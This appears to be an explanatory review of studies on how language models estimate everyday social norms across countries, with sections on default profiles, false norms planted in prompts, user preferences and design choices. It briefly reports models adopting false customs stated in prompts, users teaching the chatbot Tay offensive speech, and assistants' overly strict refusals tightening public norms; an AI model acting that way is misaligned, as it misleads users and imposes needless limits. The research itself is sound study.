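| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

GPT-5 would put two randomly chosen societies in the right order about 71 percent of the time for kissing, but only 52 percent for talking.

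Societies are easier to rank when they differ a lot, so the researchers adjusted for how much societies differ on each scenario. The vulgarity marker still correlated with cross-cultural accuracy at 0.48 to 0.54. How inconsiderate people found an act made almost no difference. The correlation for GPT-5 stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 when the researchers left out any one behavior. But with only 15 behaviors, three of them much more vulgar than the rest, it is hard to know whether vulgarity itself explains the correlation.

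Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar acts. Most people already know that couples kiss in public more freely in some countries than in others, but few write about whether people in a country approve of reading newspapers in restaurants.

Another possibility is that models can use a shortcut for kissing. Societies with a more individualistic morality, which tend to be secular and liberal, are especially lenient about vulgar acts. A model that had learned only which countries are secular could therefore rank them fairly well by how acceptable kissing is. This would not work as well for talking on a bus. If the shortcut explains the result, a high score for kissing is weak evidence that a model knows a country's everyday norms.

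### Are richer countries easier to estimate?

Without the level offset, errors were smaller in more developed societies. Their correlation with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, was between −0.52 and −0.77 for the four models. Two features of the survey data, rather than greater coverage of rich countries in the training text, account for most of this link.

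Two features of a society help explain why language models' estimates of norms fit better in more developed societies. One is how unusual the society's norms are, and the other is how sharply its people distinguish between scenarios. The models exaggerate differences between scenarios, so their estimates fit best where people make strong distinctions themselves, as people in developed societies tend to do. With both features adjusted for, development made no clear difference to the fit for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, and only a small one for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

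Development may still matter, because it correlates at 0.71 with how sharply people distinguish between scenarios, which makes the two hard to separate. Careless survey answers may also explain part of the gap in accuracy. If more participants in poorer countries answered carelessly, their random answers would blur the differences between scenarios, and the models would seem less accurate there even if they had learned every country's norms equally well.

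Within societies, the models' estimates correlated more strongly with people's ratings in the West (0.86 to 0.91) than in Africa (0.76 to 0.79). Another measure is how much of a society's departure from the worldwide average a model recovers. If people in a country rate a scenario 1 point above average and the model places it 0.25 points above, the model recovers a quarter of the difference. By this measure, the models did no better in the West (18 to 29 percent) than in Asia (26 to 44 percent). Western norms may be easy to estimate partly because they resemble what the models report for all societies.

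The models were not clearly better or worse at estimating norms in tight societies than in loose ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the distinctive features of a society's norms somewhat better where people described their country as tighter, but these links were no longer clear after adjusting for region.

### Prompts in local languages

Survey participants answered in local languages, but the main prompts were in English, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated the task for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in the language of each society's questionnaire. Cross-cultural accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and errors fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The differences between societies in the models' answers also grew. For GPT-5.4, compression went from 0.41 to 0.72, closing about half of the gap to 1. For the other models, local languages closed 22 to 69 percent of the gap.

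Asking a language model about a country in that country's own language can widen the differences between its estimates without making them more accurate. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages. When they switched from English to each country's own language, the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates rose from 41 to 80 percent of the spread in the survey. The model still recovered only about 40 percent of the actual differences between the four countries, and the added variation was unrelated to what people there think.

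Translation itself can create such variation. If the word for "inappropriate" is harsher in Turkish than in German, a model may give lower ratings in Turkish even if it has the same information about both countries. The survey could have the same problem, since people also answered translated questions. A local-language prompt might then match the survey better partly because the wording affects both in the same way.

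Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a comparison without this problem, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries. The researchers measured this with a slope, which would be 1 if a model reproduced the differences fully and 0 if its estimates were unrelated to them. The slopes were between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. This is only one pair of countries, but the estimates would give someone traveling from one to the other almost no guidance on what to do differently.

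### When nobody names a country

People often ask language models for advice without saying where they are. To find each model's default profile, Eriksson and colleagues asked the model to rate the 150 scenarios without naming a society, then compared its ratings with its estimates for each of the 90 societies.

The default profiles of GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were closest to those models' estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's default profile was closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. On average, a model's default profile differed from its estimates for the United States by 0.11 to 0.20 points, and from the mean of its estimates for all societies by 0.19 to 0.30 points. These differences are small partly because the models' estimates for different countries are so similar.

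The United States is not simply a typical country in these estimates. It ranked between 40th and 81st out of 90 societies by how close each one's estimates were to the mean of the others. The default profile does not match real American opinion especially well either, since the American survey averages ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness to it. The default is therefore closest to each model's own estimates for the United States, including their errors.

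If a woman asks an assistant how to refuse a dish at her partner's parents' table but doesn't say which country they live in, the assistant could advise her as if the parents were American. She may not notice, because the answer need not mention a country.

American companies developed all four models, and models from elsewhere may have different defaults. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, prompted two American and two Chinese models to agree or disagree with statements from a debate website. The American models generally agreed that employers should not be allowed to offer unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Overall, the two groups' answers differed in roughly the same directions as survey scores for the two countries. DeepSeek was a partial exception because its answers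 about hierarchy resembled those of the American models.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the comparison used only statements on which the two groups differed. The comparison also covered political and social values rather than everyday norms, and its models are older than those in the 90-society test. Negru and colleagues think the models' values could come from the original training text or from later tuning, and they consider tuning more plausible. Switching the prompt between English and Chinese made no detectable difference for most values, so writing in one's own language may not change a model's default.

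### A static picture of norms

A model's information about a society may be accurate for an earlier period but out of date. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated changes with the changes between the 2011 study and the new survey.

| Model | Correlation with measured change | Same, without headphones | Right direction |
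|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.24 | −0.08 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.35 | 65% |

Always answering that people had become more permissive would have given the right direction of change for 56 percent of the scenarios, and every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro was right less often. The estimates from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem to contain some information about change, but only when the scenarios with headphones are included. It takes little knowledge of culture to guess that wearing headphones in public has become more acceptable. The measured changes are also uncertain because the two surveys had different participants and procedures.

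More careful surveys give a similar result for social attitudes. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) took questions that the World Values Survey and a similar program had asked in the same country in different years. They used data from 72 countries, with answers weighted to represent each population. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.4, what percentage of people would choose each answer in the earlier year and in the later one.

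The models could often predict attitudes for one year but not how they changed. Where attitudes had shifted at least moderately between two years, both of a model's predictions were closer to the real answers from the same one of those years in 80 to 87 percent of cases. Each prediction was closer to the answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 percent of cases, even though Saha and colleagues had kept only the questions and countries on which each model did best. For example, Canadians' attitudes towards abortion changed markedly between 1999 and 2022, but Llama-3.3-70B predicted much the same answers for both years.

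### How far the results apply

The survey in the 90-society test used convenience samples, mostly of students. If those samples misrepresent their countries, a model could be right about a country and still get a low score. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general. Its estimates changed considerably, but their cross-cultural accuracy against the students' ratings was only 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The difference between students and everyone else is therefore unlikely to be the main problem, though the samples could still be unrepresentative in other ways, such as by region or class.

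A more serious limit is that the survey left out many of the customs that differ most between countries. Models might do better on customs that travel guides describe at length and worse on local rules that outsiders seldom write about.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. The models understated the differences between societies whether the researchers asked for people's average rating, asked directly how appropriate an act is in the country, or used a scale from 0 to 100. The main prompt was missing a space, so it read "the appropriateness ofargue at a party", but correcting this for part of the data made little difference.

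The models had little or no opportunity to reason before answering. GPT-5.4 produced no reasoning, and extended thinking was off for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a median of about 300 tokens, or word fragments, of reasoning per answer. These two had the highest cross-cultural accuracy before the correction for noise, but the four models differ in many other ways, so it is unclear whether reasoning was the cause. A model that first reasoned about a country's religion, public transport and manners might do better than one that must give a number immediately.

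AI companies have also released newer models since. Eriksson and colleagues used some of them, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, to review drafts of their paper, but did not test them. A newer version does not always do better on this task, since GPT-5.4's estimates were more compressed and had larger errors and a stricter offset than GPT-5's. But the difference in reasoning could explain that, so the figures for these four models are a poor guide to how later ones would perform.

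The test also had no questions about sanctions, which a user may need to know about. A model that estimates ratings well might still fail to apply what it knows to a complicated case. *CultureForest* (2026), a test that builds questions from individual norms, found a gap between models' knowledge of cultural norms and their ability to reason with them.

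## How one model could judge norm strength in each context

A language model that distinguishes poorly between countries can still give good advice if it gathers more details about the case and accounts for uncertainty. The table breaks the judgment into five steps, using the example of a woman who asks whether she may refuse a dish at her first meal with her partner's parents.

| Step | In the example |
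|---|---|
| Identify the setting | A first dinner at the parents' home, perhaps on a holiday |
| Decide whose norms govern | Probably the parents', since they are the hosts, though they may have grown up in another country |
| Estimate disapproval and agreement | How rude the parents would find a refusal, and whether the rest of the family would see it the same way |
| Estimate the sanction | An awkward silence, or no further invitations |
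| Act, hedge or ask | Answer plainly, explain what the answer depends on, or ask where the parents are from |

The setting comes first because it usually matters more than the country, and models are already fairly good at telling settings apart.

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) points out that users normally know where they are, who else is involved and why they are asking, while a chatbot has only their message. The paper suggests giving models more context, such as the user's region, the social roles of the people involved, local holidays and the purpose of the app. The user's age, gender and race would sometimes help too, but this information is private, and a model that uses it can easily learn to discriminate. Asking the user avoids some of these problems, because the user decides what to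 reveal.

### Whose norms apply

The country a visitor is in doesn't always determine whose norms apply. Leibo and colleagues quote a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a traveler who is stranded overnight and thinks of phoning an old friend. She would call without a second thought in Dallas, but she would hesitate in Tokyo, where she knows a former exchange student called Kisho. He might feel obliged to entertain her at short notice, but he might also be hurt to learn that she had been in town and hadn't called. Since either choice could offend him, it wouldn't help for an assistant to just tell Martha to be careful. It would do better to ask about Kisho, who has lived abroad and may not expect her to behave like a Japanese friend.

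In a multinational office, the people in one conversation may follow different norms. Suppose a manager in Amsterdam notices errors in a plan that a colleague in Bangkok is presenting by video. The manager thinks keeping quiet is dishonest, but the colleague expects people to raise errors indirectly. The best guide is probably how staff at their company usually handle such meetings. Two people may also have their own understanding. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an employee whose manager lets them leave early on Fridays to pick up a child, regardless of what the contract says.

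If the assistant can't find out, it can suggest something acceptable to everyone involved, such as listing the errors in a private message. This works well for a single decision, but someone who always follows the strictest norm among colleagues from ten countries will say very little.

An online group may have developed norms of its own, so its members' countries may hardly matter. Leibo and colleagues cite research in which automated filters gave high toxicity scores to posts by drag queens, who often use insults affectionately among themselves. An assistant could learn a group's norms from its written rules and from records of which posts led moderators to ban someone. These records show actual sanctions, which surveys of everyday norms don't measure, but they don't include milder penalties, such as members ignoring a newcomer.

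### Combining scarce local data with a general average

Researchers can't collect hundreds of ratings of every act in every town, so a model has to combine a few local ratings with ratings from elsewhere. Partial pooling does this by giving more weight to whichever source is more informative.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. On the scale from −2.5 to 2.5, people worldwide rate eating on a bus at 0.5 on average, while 20 people in one society rate it at −0.7. The true averages of different societies have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the ratings of people within a society have a standard deviation of 1.4. The weight of the local ratings is then

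local weight = 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.4² / 20) = 0.72,

and the estimate is 0.72 × (−0.7) + 0.28 × 0.5 = −0.36. The local average counts for most of the estimate but not all of it, because an average of only 20 ratings can easily be off by 0.3 points through chance. With other numbers of ratings and the same averages, the result would be as follows.

| Local ratings | Local weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
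| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.72 | −0.36 |
| 200 | 0.96 | −0.65 |

With 20 ratings, the society's true average could still be anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.2. There is roughly a 91 percent chance that it is below zero, which would mean that people disapprove on the whole. But if individual ratings follow a bell curve around −0.36, only about 60 percent of people object to eating on the bus. An assistant should therefore keep an estimate of the spread as well as the average.

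The formula assumes that the 20 people are a random sample of their society. If they are all students in the capital, the formula will give them too much weight. The general average can also be regional. For a small town in Mississippi, where norms may be stricter than in California, the average for the American South would be a better starting point than the global one.

### Why exaggerating the differences would add error

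The 90-society test showed that models make societies look too alike. Stretching the differences between a model's estimates until they are as large as the real differences would make the estimates worse.

Suppose a model's estimate for one society is d points above the average of its estimates for all societies. If the relationship is roughly a straight line, the best guess for how far the society really is above average is d multiplied by

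cross-cultural accuracy / compression.

For GPT-5, this is 0.27 / 0.49, or about 0.55. This is a rough calculation from averages that Eriksson and colleagues published, not one of their results. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.56 for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four numbers are below 1, so the best way to use the models' estimates is to shrink the estimated differences further. GPT-5's differences are already smaller than the real ones, but they point in the wrong direction often enough that they should be smaller still.

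The table shows how each treatment would affect GPT-5's average squared error, excluding errors in the overall level. On this scale, 100 is the error from giving every society the same, correct average.

| Treatment of GPT-5's differences between societies | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 100 |
| Shrink them to 55 percent | 93 |
| Leave them as they are | 98 |
| Stretch them to the size of the real differences | 146 |

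Stretching gives a much larger error than ignoring the country. It would give a smaller error only where cross-cultural accuracy is above 0.5, as it is for kissing. Even the best rescaling removes only 7 percent of the error. Rescaling can't add knowledge that a model lacks about a society, so the models need better information, such as local ratings or details from the user.

### How the sanction changes the advice

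An assistant can make two kinds of mistake. It can encourage someone to do something that people punish, or it can discourage something that nobody would have minded. Let P be the cost of the punished act, N the cost of needless caution and p the chance that the act would bring the punishment. Encouraging the act then costs p × P on average, and advising caution costs (1 − p) × N. Caution is the better advice when

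p > N / (N + P).

If doing an act that gets punished is four times as bad as being needlessly cautious, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. The user should hold back even though the act would probably be fine.

The severity of the sanction therefore changes the advice even when people disapprove equally. For example, people in two cities might equally dislike eating on buses, but in one they stare at anyone who eats, and in the other the driver orders the person off. A hungry passenger in each city is on a long-distance bus, where there is only a 30 percent chance that the usual norm applies. If a stare is as unpleasant as staying hungry, the threshold is 50 percent and the passenger should eat. If being ordered off is four times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent and the passenger should wait.

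Asking the user is often better. Suppose a question is a fifth as bad for the user as needless caution, a punished act is four times as bad as needless caution, and the answer settles the matter. Asking is the best choice whenever p is between 5 and 80 percent. In practice the range would be narrower, because users often can't say how strict their hosts are. They can more easily say where the dinner is and who will be there.

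The rule works only if the estimates it uses are unbiased. The four models in the 90-society test rated acts as less acceptable than people did, so estimates like theirs are already cautious before an assistant adds a safety margin. P is also hard to estimate, because there is little data on how people punish everyday breaches, and a country's tightness score is a poor substitute.

### When the prompt describes the local norm

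A model can also get information from its prompt, if the user or a document describes the local custom. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested how models use such descriptions. Its benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present. According to the guide, the host should put it aside and open it later.

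Some prompts named the country, some stated the true norm, and some stated a false one, in this case that people open presents immediately. Three models then wrote advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice matched the guide. Human raters agreed with these judgments about 86 percent of the time.

| Information in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
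|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor norm | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| True norm | 76% | 77% | 82% |
| Country and true norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and false norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

Naming the country in the prompt improved the advice considerably, mostly for countries outside the English-speaking world. When the prompt gave no information, the advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7 to 9 points. When the models were told only the country and had to choose between two answers, they were right 76 to 87 percent of the time, so multiple-choice tests overestimate the quality of the advice models give.

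The models answered less accurately when given a false norm than when given no information, even though they often had the right answer available. With a false norm, Llama still answered correctly in only about a quarter of the scenarios that it had answered correctly from the country alone. When Arif and colleagues blocked the text of the false norm from influencing the rest of the model's processing, Llama gave the right answer in 89 percent of those scenarios.

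The way the prompt presented a false norm strongly affected how often the models followed it. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, the models gave the correct advice in only 5 to 8 percent of cases. When the user expressed doubt about the norm, the figure rose to 43 percent for Llama, 60 percent for Gemma and 91 percent for Qwen.

Trusting a guidebook isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model is right about a country's customs 75 percent of the time and a source is right 90 percent of the time, on questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the odds that the source is right are

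(0.90 / 0.10) / (0.75 / 0.25) = 3 to 1.

The model should then follow the source. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1 to 2 and the model should keep its own answer. In CultureLens the contradictory norm is always false, but many of the customs users describe are presumably real. The results are worrying mainly because the models gave so little weight to their own information and rarely mentioned the conflict. Of the answers that didn't match the guide, only 5 to 14 percent expressed doubt about the false norm.

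Arif and colleagues also trained the models on examples. Training them only to answer correctly when given the country made them even more likely to accept a false norm. When the examples included false norms and corrections, the models resisted false norms 85 to 92 percent of the time, and did about as well for countries that were not in the training data. But their advice matched the guide 5 to 7 percentage points less often when the prompt stated a true norm. A model with this training could also wrongly correct someone who describes a real custom of their own community.

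The three models are much smaller than the leading commercial models, which may resist false norms more often. All prompts were in English. The benchmark treats each country as having one set of customs, so a statement it counts as false may be true of many families there.

### When the user prefers something else

Even an assistant that knows a norm perfectly has to decide what to tell someone who would rather not follow it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) studies this conflict between norms and preferences with a benchmark called PACT. In one scenario, guests in Japan are expected to take off their shoes, but one guest prefers to keep them on. The model must choose between following the norm and allowing the preference, and the paper doesn't treat either answer as correct.

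Mistral-7B almost always chose the norm, while Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-5.4-mini often allowed the preference. Most models allowed it more readily when the other person in the scenario shared it, which seems sensible, since a host who doesn't care about shoes is unlikely to be offended. They were also more lenient about preferences based on health or identity than about those based on convenience. Part of the difference between models comes from the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, which made Llama more lenient and Mistral stricter.

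The models' answers varied more by country than by age or gender. On average, they upheld the norm more in most of Asia and the Middle East, and allowed the preference more in Western and Latin American countries. Borah and colleagues note that this pattern loosely resembles the theory of tight and loose cultures. But in the 90-society survey, Brazilians rated everyday behavior about as strictly as the Japanese did, so lenient answers about someone in Brazil may reflect the country's reputation more than its norms. The answers were also more lenient towards foreigners than locals, which is reasonable, but surveys of everyday norms haven't tested this difference.

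The researchers asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of these situations and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least about situations in their own country. One explanation is that people notice exceptions and disagreements at home but rely on simple ideas about places they don't know. If so, a model that learns about a country mainly from what outsiders write will make that country's norms look more unanimous than they are.

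None of the models was good at predicting which situations people would disagree about. The highest correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was 0.24. Asking the models to answer as a person of a given country, age and gender didn't consistently bring their answers closer to people's.

PACT allows only two answers, while a good adviser might suggest a compromise, such as asking the host for slippers. The results also depend on how the researchers ask the question. Mistral was the strictest model in the main test, but on the survey questions it was among the models closest to people in how often it favored the norm. On the same questions, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama, the most lenient models in the main test, chose the norm more often than people did.

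### One model, many models or a common standard

Developers could handle differences in norms by building a single model that adapts to what it learns about the context. They could also let communities run their own models, or apply one standard everywhere and adjust it locally. These designs overlap, and most real systems will probably mix them.

Much of the evidence from CultureLens favors a single model that adapts. When given the country and a correct description of the norm, even small models gave advice that matched the guide more than 90 percent of the time. However, someone has to supply the correct descriptions.

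In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue for many models instead of one. They think a single standard for every situation would produce a model that tries to please everyone and pleases nobody, and that even a system capable of handling every context would become bland if it had to operate in all of them. They propose that a company provide a base model with fundamental safeguards, and that communities and app developers copy and adapt that model. A comedy-writing app for a religiously conservative country would then follow different norms from one for a secular country, and an online forum could train a moderator on its own history.

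That last claim is too strong. A model becomes bland if its designers don't know whether it will be used in a library or a casino and choose behavior that is safe in both. They don't have to make that choice if the model can tell where it is. Leibo and colleagues give the example of two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy, that run on the same model. The user shows which norms apply by choosing which app to open. The main change in their proposal is that a community sets its own norms, within limits, instead of relying on a distant company to guess them.

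Scarce data is a problem for separate models too. If a group has only a few examples to train on, its model still relies largely on the base model's norms, just as the estimate from five local ratings in the bus example stays closer to the general average than to the local one. Training by users can also go wrong. Leibo and colleagues recall Tay, a chatbot that some users deliberately taught to speak offensively.

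Companies that run the largest assistants combine a common standard with local adjustments. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts human safety and human rights first and sets out a chain of command for resolving conflicting instructions. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that OpenAI's systems should also be locally relevant, which includes speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting cultural norms and values. These aims can conflict, for example where a local law or custom restricts what people may say about religion.

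According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company updated the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The first change applies to the false customs in CultureLens, which are false premises. Under the second, an assistant with a poor grasp of how countries differ should say so to someone planning a trip.

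*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, including honesty, helpfulness and care for the world. The company used to give its models a list of standalone principles, but it now explains the reasons for the behavior it wants so that they can exercise judgment in unfamiliar situations. This approach could suit everyday norms. A rule such as "respect local customs" doesn't help when customs conflict, but a model that can reason about why customs matter can weigh the awkwardness of breaking one against the risk of an allergic reaction. However, the model may judge by the customs most familiar from its training.

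Leibo and colleagues doubt that any common standard can be neutral, because even abstract principles reflect the assumptions of the people who write them. But their proposal also depends on shared safeguards in the base model. They discuss an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and conclude that there is no single answer to whether the provider should intervene. Leibo and colleagues therefore disagree with the companies mainly about how much the common standard should cover.

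#### Stereotyping by country

A single model that adapts to context is the most likely to stereotype people, because the country is often the only context it has. It may give a secular family in Istanbul the same advice as a devout family in a Turkish village. The best remedy is more specific information. If the woman says her partner's parents are vegetarians who hate formality, the model should give those details far more weight than their nationality.

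Separate models can reduce guessing, since people who join a forum or open an app have already shown which norms they accept. But a model for an entire country would still have to reflect one version of its culture, probably that of the majority or the government. A common standard doesn't require guessing nationality explicitly, but it may still do so implicitly, because the default profiles of the four models in the 90-society test resembled their estimates for the United States or Australia.

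#### Disagreement within a society

Leibo and colleagues describe two ways a model can represent disagreement. It can present the range of reasonable views in one answer, or it can vary its answers so that together they match the spread of opinion in the population. Varying the answers is useful for simulating a survey but bad for giving advice. If 60 percent of people object to eating on the bus, an assistant that varied its answers would tell six in ten passengers to wait and the rest to go ahead. It should tell all of them that opinions are divided and explain what might happen if they eat.

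Giving a community its own model may not help the minority within it. People who dislike a forum's norms can move to another, and Leibo and colleagues expect many to do so, though they acknowledge that close ties can make moving difficult. Leaving one's neighbors or in-laws is much harder. A common standard can protect minorities on serious matters such as safety and human rights, but it can't settle questions of everyday manners, such as whether guests should finish their plates.

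#### Users who want to depart from local norms

Some people break norms on purpose. Leibo and colleagues cite Rosa Parks, who defied racial segregation on a bus in Alabama, as someone who broke a norm to weaken it. Most cases are smaller, such as a guest who doesn't drink alcohol and won't join a toast. The decision rule can account for such preferences by making N larger when the guest minds complying more. With N at 3 instead of 1 and P still at 4, the threshold rises from 20 to 43 percent, so the guest should accept a greater risk of giving offense.

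When the user bears the consequences, an assistant can describe the likely reaction, suggest a polite way to refuse and leave the decision to them. One PACT scenario involves a visitor to Afghanistan who would rather not cover her hair. Accurate information about the danger, including the law and how it is enforced, would help her far more than a lecture on respecting other cultures. If an act would harm other people, the user's preference should carry less weight.

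An adaptable model can judge how strong a norm is in each context if its developers don't train it to treat every norm as binding. This may be harder for a community's model, since its purpose is to uphold the community's norms. Leibo and colleagues accept that people may set up an assistant as they like for private use, but expect the group's norms to apply once it deals with others. Under a common standard, this depends on how much freedom the company allows.

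An assistant can also enforce norms, since users may experience its refusals or reproaches as sanctions, as Leibo and colleagues point out. If many people read the assistant's judgments, these may influence what the public considers appropriate, so Leibo and colleagues want developers to consider whether users would accept such sanctions as legitimate. The effect could be large if the model overestimates how strict norms are. Users who follow its advice would avoid harmless acts, and others would see those acts less often. Because people tend to find common acts more acceptable than rare ones, the norms could then tighten to match the model's mistake.
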